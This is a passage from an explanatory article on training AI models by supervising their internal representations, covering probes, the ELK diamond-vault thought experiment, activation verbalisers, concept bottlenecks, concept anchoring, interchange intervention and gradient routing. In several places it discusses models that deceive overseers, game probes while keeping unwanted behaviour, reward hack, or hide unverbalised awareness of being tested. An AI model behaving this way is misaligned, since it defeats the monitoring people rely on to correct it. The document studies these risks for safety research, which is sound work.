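- Add a probe score to the reward in reinforcement learning without backpropagating through the probe. The model learns only which of its attempts scored well.
- Alter the activations during training, by adding a steering vector or removing the direction of an unwanted concept.
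- Do any of these while regularly retraining the tool, so that it keeps up with the model.

Under this definition, ordinary reward models supervise outputs, even though they use the same formula as a linear probe. Developers have trained models against reward models for years, and someone in the discussion under Nanda's post remarks that they are basically probes. A typical reward model is a language model that reads a finished answer and computes a score w·h + b, where h comes from its own last layer, not from the model being trained. Two models that write the same answer therefore get the same reward, however they arrived at it.

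The reward that Prasad and colleagues used for factual corrections is closer to the boundary of latent-representation supervision. Their probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the same text always gets the same score, and the reward can't detect a change in how the model being trained produces that text. The method still counts because its information comes from the model's own representations from before training.

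Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish between expression, which is how much of a concept a model's outputs or activations contain, and reliance, which is whether the model bases its output on the concept. A frozen copy or a separate model can often judge expression. But an outside judge can see that a CV mentions the applicant's gender without seeing whether a screening model's score depends on it. Fel and colleagues argue that judging reliance requires the screening model's own computation. You could also change the gender on the CV and see whether the score changes, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality in their loan experiment, but this only works for concepts you can change in the input without changing much else.

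### Six premises

The argument for this kind of training has six premises:

1. Good outputs on the training data leave open which solution a model has learned.
2. Supervising the written steps does not close the gap.
3. The solutions that remain differ internally in ways that predict how they will behave.
4. Developers can read or control those differences.
5. A training signal on them changes the computation and not merely the reading.
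6. The benefit is worth the cost.

The transformers that learned different bracket rules from the same strings support the claim about outputs, and the models that gave plausible but incomplete reasons for their answers support the claim about written steps. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds evidence about written steps. It reports that models trained on the intermediate states of a computation applied its rule correctly to longer sequences than models trained only on answers, but that a finite set of worked examples still did not settle how the rule should continue beyond those examples. Models can also do more and more without writing anything. A post on Nanda's user page reports that OpenAI's Astra can do 7.2 arithmetic steps in a row in a single pass through its layers, compared with 4.1 for the next best models.

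If all six premises hold, even a weak signal could be enough. Fel and colleagues write the training objective as

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ ω(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, R is the ordinary task loss, ω measures how far the model's internals break a rule that the developers have set, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two solvers both have a task loss of 0.010. One reacts to the word "every" and has ω = 0.9, and the other works out what the question asks for and has ω = 0.1. With λ = 0.01, their totals are 0.019 and 0.011. The task loss alone can't separate the two solvers, so any positive λ breaks the tie.

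If the sound solver had a slightly higher task loss, the penalty would have to make up the difference:

λ > (R_sound − R_cue) / (ω_cue − ω_sound).

For a loss gap of 0.004, this gives λ > 0.004/0.8 = 0.005, so λ = 0.01 would still be enough. Nanda makes a similar point without algebra, arguing that gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so if a desirable solution is available, an intervention only has to be harder to get around than that solution is to learn.

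A third solver could still react to "every" but have activations that give a reading of 0.1. Its total would also be 0.011, so the penalty would do nothing to discourage it. The main dispute about premise 5 is whether training tends to find solvers like this one, and only experiments can settle it.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

A thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the best-known illustration of why someone might need to look inside a model, and why looking may not be enough. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or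 tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

The developers therefore attach a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these questions right. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

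Both reporters have the same training loss. If the labelers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes.

A reporter, like a probe, is a readout from a model's activations. The human simulator is a reporter that could use the model's representation of the diamond but doesn't. So a probe for "the diamond is in the room", trained on people's labels, might instead detect "a person would think the diamond is in the room". Reading the internals doesn't remove the underspecification, because both solutions fit the probe's training examples.

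Christiano and colleagues conclude that choosing between the reporters seems to require information beyond their behaviour. They consider adding penalties based on how a reporter computes its answers. If the reporters had equal losses, training would then favour the one with the smaller penalty. They also describe how each penalty could fail.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
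|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| Computation time | The simulator has to reason through that model for every question | The training questions may need little reasoning, while looking things up in a huge predictor is slow |
| Reading late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator has to wait for the predicted footage | A reporter may be able to tell early on that no person will notice the theft |
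| Working with many different predictors | The simulator only needs the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage the same way | A bad reporter can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across similar situations | The simulator reports tampering only where a person could spot it | A bad reporter can learn to keep its answers consistent |

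Later proposals had similar problems. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter could get this reward by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. The center has since worked on a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour mechanistically, which it sees as the most promising approach to the problem.

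Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples do not show that failure is likely. They think training might well find the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. They also say that the penalties would make human simulation harder. The thought experiment does show that a probe's accuracy on cases people can label is not enough to establish what it will do on cases they can't.

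### Whether the differences show on familiar inputs

If two networks give different outputs for a new input, they must compute something different on that input. The third premise also requires this difference to be visible on inputs developers already have, because they want to train on it before the new input arrives.

A model's internals sometimes contain information about how it will behave in other settings. By examining a transformer's attention heads on familiar strings, Li and colleagues could partly predict which bracket rule it would apply. Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict some of the misalignment that followed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding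 this difference to the activations as a steering vector made the model produce text similar to the fine-tuning data.

But a simple example shows that two networks can have the same activations on every familiar input and still behave differently later. Let one compute f(x) = x and the other

g(x) = x + 100·max(0, x − 10).

For every input up to 10, the extra neuron in the second network outputs 0, and everything else is the same. At x = 11, the first network outputs 11 and the second outputs 111. If all the training inputs are below 10, no probe of their activations on those inputs could distinguish the networks. Someone would have to inspect the weights or try a larger input. Similarly, a language model could have a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. The premise is therefore much more plausible for behaviour that occurs all the time, such as reacting to the word "every", than for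 behaviour that training never triggers.

An internal difference may also be irrelevant to behaviour. For example, narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that reveal what a model was trained on but not how it will generalise. Developers would therefore need to test whether a difference affects behaviour, by intervening on it, before they had good reason to train on it.

### How well people can read a model's internals

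The fourth premise doesn't always require reading a model's representations, since gradient routing controls where a network learns something without first finding a representation of it. Most other methods do require it, and the best tools for reading representations have improved quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns an activation vector into a few short passages of English.

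It uses two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of a token and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild h, and trains the reconstructor to rebuild it more accurately. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

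FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions that the reconstructor could use but people could not. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

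The descriptions have already helped find a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, and sometimes before anything in the prompt indicated this. This suggested a cause, and Anthropic then found training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

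The method can also find suspicions that a model does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was taking a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, and both sessions with such signs were about designing evaluations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards representing a test.

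Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, turned both descriptions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors. This worked about half the time, so the descriptions imprecisely capture something the model uses.

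Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report several limits. The descriptions often include false details. One description of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, particularly when a theme recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fel and colleagues likewise warn that such reports can reflect the reader's knowledge instead of the model's. Some information might not be expressible in words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

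The verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run on every token during a production model's reinforcement learning. Probes and sparse autoencoders may need little enough compute for that, but a probe covers one concept, and a sparse autoencoder covers only what is in its dictionary. The verbaliser is the most informative tool for reading activations available in 2026, but it is therefore better suited to auditing a model than to supplying a continuous training signal.

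Doubts about reliability go beyond this method. Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector for language models, and Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether current methods are enough for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to methods it could test on practical tasks. More tests of this kind are appearing, including WorkspaceBench, which has 3,356 questions that check how well a tool can describe the intermediate results of a model's computation.

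Supporters can reply that a training signal requires much less than a full account of the model. Suppose a probe for deception correctly classifies 95% of deceptive answers and 95% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 100 is deceptive. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about five flags in six are false alarms. A flag is therefore not enough to accuse a model of lying, but the probe could still be useful as a penalty in training, because a deceptive answer would be 19 times as likely as an honest one to be penalised. This reply assumes that the probe's errors are random. If the probe consistently misses a certain kind of deception, training will favour that kind.

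### Intentional design and its cheaper rivals

Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the most ambitious case for supervising latent representations in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He describes current training as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and repeat. He proposes an alternative called intentional design, in which developers would use interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose how much of it to keep.

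McGrath gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath used a sparse autoencoder to split the weight update for this text into labelled features. Some concerned arithmetic or pirates, and others concerned encouraging language or phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then choose to teach the model only the arithmetic. McGrath admits that this particular problem can be solved in other ways, such as writing the same solutions without the pirate talk. He argues more broadly that developers have so far had to choose between writing a program by hand and accepting any solution that gives the right outputs, and that there are many useful options between the two.

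Goodfire has a commercial interest in this being true. Its *Large Language Models* page offers customers a way to "train language models with the precision of writing software", and Fel and colleagues' paper also comes from the company. McGrath nevertheless acknowledges that current tools mostly look for straight directions in activation space, while many representations have more complicated shapes, and that the meaning of a feature can drift as the weights change, which would make a reader out of date partway through training.

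*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a post from outside the company, offers some support by arguing that human brains already do something similar. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, even though they can't see the friend, so the brain's reward must respond to an internal belief. The analogy suggests that the idea can work in some systems, but the post agrees with the critics about straightforward versions for language models.

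The rival view is that developers could get most of the benefit from broader training data and better behavioural tests, which they already know how to use. Some evidence supports this. More varied recordings reduced the effect of the random seed in Ginjala and colleagues' speech models, and a larger share of relevant examples made all of Zhao and colleagues' copies learn the same skill. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which probes added little because the cheats were crude and already visible in the output. The subtle cheats that a probe might have helped with came up too rarely for training to reward them.

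McGrath replies that broad data are expensive and unreliable, because developers have to guess in advance which unwanted lessons a dataset contains. He gives emergent misalignment as an example of a lesson that is hard to anticipate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own experience, so developers have no dataset to read beforehand.

Christiano and colleagues give a more basic reason why better data might run out. In their vault, a trusted person could operate the machinery, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would fit all of these labels. It would give wrong answers only when the AI used a trick no person could have devised, and no person could have labeled that case.

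So the choice depends on what developers are trying to prevent. When they can check a behaviour from the output, as with obvious cheating on tests, data and behavioural tests are probably the better option. Internal signals are most useful for questions like those Nanda raises, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it detected that someone was watching. They can also save money when the output can be checked but checking is slow. Goodfire paid for fact-checking once, to train its hallucination probes, and could then run the probes quickly and cheaply throughout reinforcement learning.

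### How hard it would be to build

People who know large training systems disagree about how hard the engineering would be. In his post, Nanda calls it "a massive pain" to bring internals into the heavily optimised software that leading companies use for training, and he expects them to do it only for a major gain. One objection in the replies is that applying a probe to the activations and adding its output to the reward should be simple. One estimate there is that the change would take "at most a few days" and would be unlikely to break anything, because a probe needs hardly any memory or computation.

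Nanda partly concedes, saying that this version would be only fairly annoying. The developers would have to apply the probe while the model writes or run the finished text through the model again, which takes significant extra compute even though the model generates nothing new. He still thinks that periodically retraining the probe during a run would be very annoying, but the respondent who estimated a few days disagrees about that too. The comparison with reward models supports the lower estimates, since companies have already built systems that score text with a linear readout from a language model's last layer.

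Much of the disagreement arises because people have different methods in mind. Using a fixed probe to supply a reward is a small addition to existing reinforcement learning, while backpropagating through readings or updating the readers during training changes the training loop. Nobody in the exchange gives measurements of the resources either approach requires.

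## Training internal representations to carry chosen concepts

The most direct way to supervise latent representations is to add a penalty on them to the task loss, as in Fel and colleagues' objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × representation loss.

Here the representation loss is low when the activations at some layer carry a concept in the form the developers chose.

Suppose one layer of the word-problem solver has the activation h = (h₁, h₂), and the developers want h₁ to be 3 whenever a problem asks for a total. On one such problem, the later layers currently work best with h = (1, 3). Then

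task loss = (h₁ − 1)² + (h₂ − 3)²

representation loss = (h₁ − 3)².

At h = (2, 2), the gradient of the task loss is (2, −2) and the gradient of the representation loss is (−2, 0). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step on the task loss alone would lower h₁ and raise h₂, while a step on the representation loss alone would raise h₁ and leave h₂ unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is (1, −2), and a step of size 0.1 moves h to (1.9, 2.2), so h₁ gets further from 3. With λ = 2, the combined gradient is (−2, −2), and the same step size moves h to (2.2, 2.2), so h₁ gets closer to 3.

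If these steps continued, h₁ would settle at (1 + 3λ)/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.5, h₁ would be 1.67 and the task loss would be 0.44 instead of 0. For λ = 2, they would be 2.33 and 1.78. Real training changes weights, so the later layers could adapt to the new value of h₁ and the conflict might disappear.

However, the later layers may not use h₁, just as a model may not use information that a probe can read from it. Concept bottlenecks, concept anchoring and interchange intervention training deal with this problem in different ways.

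### Predictions that must pass through labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from its scores for a list of concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary image networks. One part, g, maps the input x to a score for each concept, and another part, f, maps the scores to the answer. Training both together minimises

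L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where y is the correct answer and cⱼ is the correct value of concept j.

Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models to grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The jointly trained model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network on the X-rays, with a root-mean-square error of 0.418 compared with 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. It was a little less accurate on the birds, getting 19.9% wrong compared with 17.5%.

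People can also correct a concept score and see the answer change. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the X-ray error to about 0.3. But when λ was only 0.01, replacing the scores with the correct values made the answers slightly worse, so the scores no longer represented the concepts they were labeled with.

The bottleneck also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share a wing colour, so the model saw each colour against many backgrounds, which made the background a less useful cue for colour. The bottleneck model still misjudged 6.9% of the attributes, compared with 3.1% in the original bird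 experiment. Concept detectors also learn from examples, so they too can learn misleading cues.

A bottleneck may let through information beyond the concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a word-problem solver scores "asks for a total" at 0.96 if the problem contains the word "every" and at 0.91 if it doesn't. Both scores mean yes, but f can use the difference to detect the word. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant that also tries to predict each part of the representation from its concept alone. If that prediction is perfect, the representation contains no information beyond the concepts.

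Another remedy is to train f on the correct concept values, so that it never learns to use information hidden in the scores. When Koh and colleagues did this, the error on birds was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. Some of the joint model's advantage may therefore have come from leakage, but the higher error may also have arisen because f was trained only on correct values and then tested on imperfect scores.

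### Concept supervision in an 8-billion-parameter language model

The company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens and can work on several positions at once. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens.

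Guide Labs built a pipeline that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from documents, then trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion chunks of text, far too many to label by hand. In a blind test, people rated how well concept names fitted lists of typical words. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This suggests that the machine-written names fit the words well, but it doesn't show that each chunk was labeled correctly.

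The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, adds up the vectors of the labelled concepts, each multiplied by its score. The second part, u, does the same for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, which the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score for a token such as "24" also splits exactly into three:

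score = k·W + u·W + ε·W,

where W is the output layer's vector for that token. If the three terms are 2.5, 2.0 and 0.5, the total is 5.0 and half of it comes from labelled concepts.

The three parts always add up to h, so the module alone doesn't stop any information from reaching the output. Guide Labs relied on training to make the model use concepts. It randomly dropped parts of the residual and minimised

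L = L_text + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep.

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens. L_concept compares the concept scores with the labels. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the module first computes the probability that a concept appears at at least one of the chunk's masked tokens. If the concept's scores at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. L_rec trains the unlabelled concepts to rebuild what the labelled ones leave out, and L_indep penalises correlation between the two groups.

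To limit leakage, Guide Labs first gave the output layer the correct labelled concepts, then gradually replaced them with the model's own predictions. It also tried removing the residual in a smaller model, but kept the residual because capability fell too much without it.

To find out whether the module's cost grows with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of compute. For each kind, they fitted a power law for the lowest loss achievable with compute C:

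loss = a·C^α.

With the module, α changed from −0.060 to −0.070 for models that predict the next token, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. A more negative α means that loss falls faster with scale, so there was no sign that the module's penalty grows in larger models. But the module made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this handicapped the smallest models most, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper.

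Steerling-8B was compared with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind the other four, which scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks. LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model, scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B in the first comparison and 21 points higher in the second. The models differ in data and compute as well as design, so these gaps don't measure the module's effect on scores. Measuring that effect would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same training and no module.

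The evidence that Steerling-8B uses its concepts is also mixed. Before instruction tuning, an average of 88% of the size of a token's score came through the concept module, but this figure includes the unlabelled concepts. In a test after pre-training, adding a concept's vector to the activations brought the concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 versus 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was worse (0.97 versus 1.59 for quality). About a third of the concepts never became active in the module. Further training, which included examples with added concept vectors, raised the scores for adding vectors to 1.25 for concept and 1.06 for quality.

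Madsen and colleagues present the fixed list of concepts as a partial answer to underspecification, because the outputs of every training run must be explained in the same terms. But those terms could still mean different things in different runs. For example, a solver could give "asks for a total" a high score because the input contains the word "every". None of the benchmarks or concept measures tests whether the module leads training to a better solution when several fit the data.

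The training also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of reinforcement learning on the concepts is unknown. Instruction tuning alone increased the measured overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, even though the loss still penalized overlap.

### Fixing a few concepts in chosen directions

Developers may care about only a few concepts. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) fixed one concept in a chosen direction and let training arrange the rest. They used small autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. These networks rescale each latent representation z to length 1, so only its direction matters.

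The chosen concept was red, and its direction v was the first dimension. For each example labelled red, the anchoring term is

1 − z·v.

If z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the term is 0.4, and training lowers it by turning z towards v. To stop all the colours from crowding together, another term averages (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples in a batch. The high power makes this repulsion very local. The value is 0.37 when z·z′ = 0.99 and only 0.00003 when z·z′ = 0.9.

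Training used about 83 red labels for 96,064 examples, or 0.09%. The labels were noisy, and even pure red was labelled only 8% of the time. But the examples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours, so the network was trained on each shade of red many times. A language model would be trained on far more varied examples of a concept, so the same fraction of labels might not be enough.

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. The first, suppression, subtracts the component of z along v while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged. The mean squared error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network produced mid-grey instead. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00.

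Ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of the first dimension to zero. It raised the error for red to 0.33, but it also raised the error for cyan, red's opposite, to 0.34, because the network had been using the same dimension for cyan. To reserve the dimension for red, Fraser and Wielopolski trained other networks with extra repulsion terms. One of these, z₁², pushes every example out of the first dimension. They made this term strong early in training, then weakened it so that anchoring could bring red back. In these networks, ablation raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the error for cyan at 0.00.

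These figures come from the most selective of the best networks in each set of 60. Suppression was consistently selective across the runs, but ablation varied more. On a measure of how closely the damage followed similarity to red, where 1 is perfect, suppression averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) and ablation averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15).

The damage to red also shows that the autoencoder uses the anchored direction. That is easier to achieve here than in a transformer, because the decoder receives only four or five numbers for each colour. Fraser and Wielopolski don't know whether information about an anchored concept could bypass the chosen direction through a transformer's residual stream. An earlier post about the project, *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, proposes eventually anchoring concepts such as deception, but notes that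 these would be much harder to label than red.

### Training on what a representation causes

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which supervises how a network's output changes when an internal representation is changed. Developers write a simple program for the task, choose a place in the network for one of the program's intermediate values, and train the network to respond to changes there as the program responds to changes in that value.

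Suppose the task is (a + b) + c, and the developers choose a group of neurons to hold a + b. One training step works like this:

1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activations of those neurons. In the program, the intermediate sum is 9.
2. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the activations of the same neurons with the saved ones.
3. Train the output towards 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output is still 6, the chosen neurons have no effect. If it is 15, they carry the other problem's full total. An output of 10 instead of 12 has a squared error of 4, and backpropagation through both runs adjusts the weights that computed the sum of 4 and 5 as well as those that combined it with 3.

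Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how this differs from checking outputs. A network has to decide whether two inputs, p and q, are both true, with true as 1 and false as 0. It computes 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and answers "true" if their sum is more than 1. Its answer is correct for all four possible inputs, so you couldn't find a fault by testing its answers.

The first number is supposed to represent p alone, but it also depends slightly on q. When p is true and q is false, the first number is 0.45. Inserting that value into a run where both are true gives 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not more than 1, so the answer changes to "false" even though p was true in both runs. The network's output matched the program's on 81.25% of such swaps, and one training update raised this to 100%.

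Geiger and colleagues proved that if the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network implements the program's structure at the chosen place. In practice they sampled pairs, and the loss did not reach zero. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the objective as the task loss plus λ times the swap loss, the same form as the other representation losses.

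One experiment used images of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test images contained those combinations.

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10% | 0.00% |
| Added loss for reading each digit from the activations | 99.64% | 0.00% |
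| New images made by swapping digits | 99.40% | 90.90% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.60% | 93.93% |
| The same, but with swaps only within a position | 99.41% | 0.09% |

The last row of the table casts doubt on the apparent result that training a concept to be present is useless and training the model to use it works. The successful version also moved activations between positions, which taught the network that a 3 means the same thing wherever it appears. Without those swaps, it failed too. Most of the gain therefore came from this extra information, and making new images provided most of the same benefit.

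Another experiment shows more clearly that a model can give right answers without performing the intended computation. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge how two sentences are related. Training on additional sentence pairs made its answers almost perfect, but the model often disagreed with the program when the researchers swapped activations. With interchange intervention training at a suitable layer, nearly all of its answers were right, both with and without swaps.

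*pyvene* (2024) describes a software library that can apply the method to transformers, including to the residual stream of GPT-2. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes. It notes that the results can depend on which part of the network the developers match to each variable. Geiger and colleagues had the same difficulty in the digit task, where layers close to the output did not work.

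### Labels, use and cost

| Design | Labels needed | Whether the model uses the concept | Cost to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Every concept for every training example | Yes, but its score may carry other information | None on X-rays, 2.4 points on birds |
| Steerling-8B | Machine-made labels for about 11 billion chunks | Partly, since unlabelled concepts and the residual also affect the output | No growth seen with scale, but not measured directly at 8 billion parameters |
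| Concept anchoring | About 83 noisy labels for one colour | Yes in colour autoencoders, but unknown in transformers | Almost none on colours |
| Interchange intervention training | A program that gives the right output after each swap | Training targets this directly | Accuracy rose in most tests, but each swap requires running the network on two inputs |

The concept determines which requirement is easiest to meet. Arithmetic has an exact program, so interchange intervention training suits a solver that should work out the requested quantity. Nobody can write such a program for honesty, so labels are more realistic, although people may disagree about them.

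Developers can also train a network both to represent a concept and to use it. In a navigation task, Geiger and colleagues gave a network commands that combined sizes and shapes in new ways. The network got 39% right after training to make the concepts readable, 66% after interchange intervention training, and 75% after both. On commands that required a new direction of travel, it got 15% right after both and less than 1% after either method alone.

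## Controlling what each training example changes inside the model

Adding a penalty on the representations gives training a second goal, which can conflict with the task. Other methods keep the ordinary loss and alter the activations during the forward pass or the gradients during backpropagation. These methods let developers influence which parts of the model an example changes and how much of what it teaches ends up in the weights.

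### Routing an example to part of the network

In gradient routing, developers choose which parts of the network each training example may change. Cloud and colleagues do this by applying a mask m to the activations a of a layer:

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stopgrad(a).

The stopgrad function returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. So x equals a for any value of m, and the mask doesn't change the model's output or loss. It only affects the backward pass, where the weights that feed a neuron with m = 1 are updated as usual and those that feed a neuron with m = 0 get no gradient through that neuron.

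For example, a network might have two neurons and output the sum of their activations, a₁ + a₂. Each neuron multiplies the input by its own weight, and both weights start at 0. For an example with input 1 and target 2, the loss is (a₁ + a₂ − 2)² = 4, and its gradient with respect to each weight is −4. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training raises both weights to 0.4. With the mask (1, 0), the loss is still 4, but only the first weight rises to 0.4.

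If training continues, the ordinary network ends with weights of (1, 1) and the masked network with (2, 0). Both give the right output, but deleting the first neuron removes everything the masked network learned from the example and only half of what the ordinary network learned.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. They also added a small penalty on the size of the 32 numbers to the ordinary loss, to encourage the halves to specialise.

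To test the split, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder that received only the half of the encoding meant for digits 5 to 9 and could not change the encoding. It redrew those digits well but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Such a split doesn't happen by default. When they trained an ordinary network on only one of the two groups, its encoding still held enough information to rebuild digits from the other group.

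They then routed a single word in a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to every dimension of the residual stream except one, across layers 6 to 18. After training, that dimension pointed most strongly towards the output "California". It also pointed towards "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Adding a single number to this dimension made the model write about California. Researchers usually search a trained model for a steering vector, but these researchers had chosen its location before training.

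### Deleting what some examples taught

Gradient routing can also remove a capability. Cloud and colleagues call their procedure expand, route, ablate:

1. Expand the network by adding new neurons to some layers.
2. Train it from scratch. On the unwanted material, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that most of the learning happens in the new ones.
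3. Ablate (delete) the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the wanted material to repair the damage.

The obvious alternative is data filtering, or leaving the unwanted material out of training. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods using a small model and a collection of children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They wanted a model that did badly on those stories but well on the rest.

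When every forest story had a label, the filtered model remained the worst at forest stories even after the researchers retrained it on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, expand, route, ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after this retraining. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

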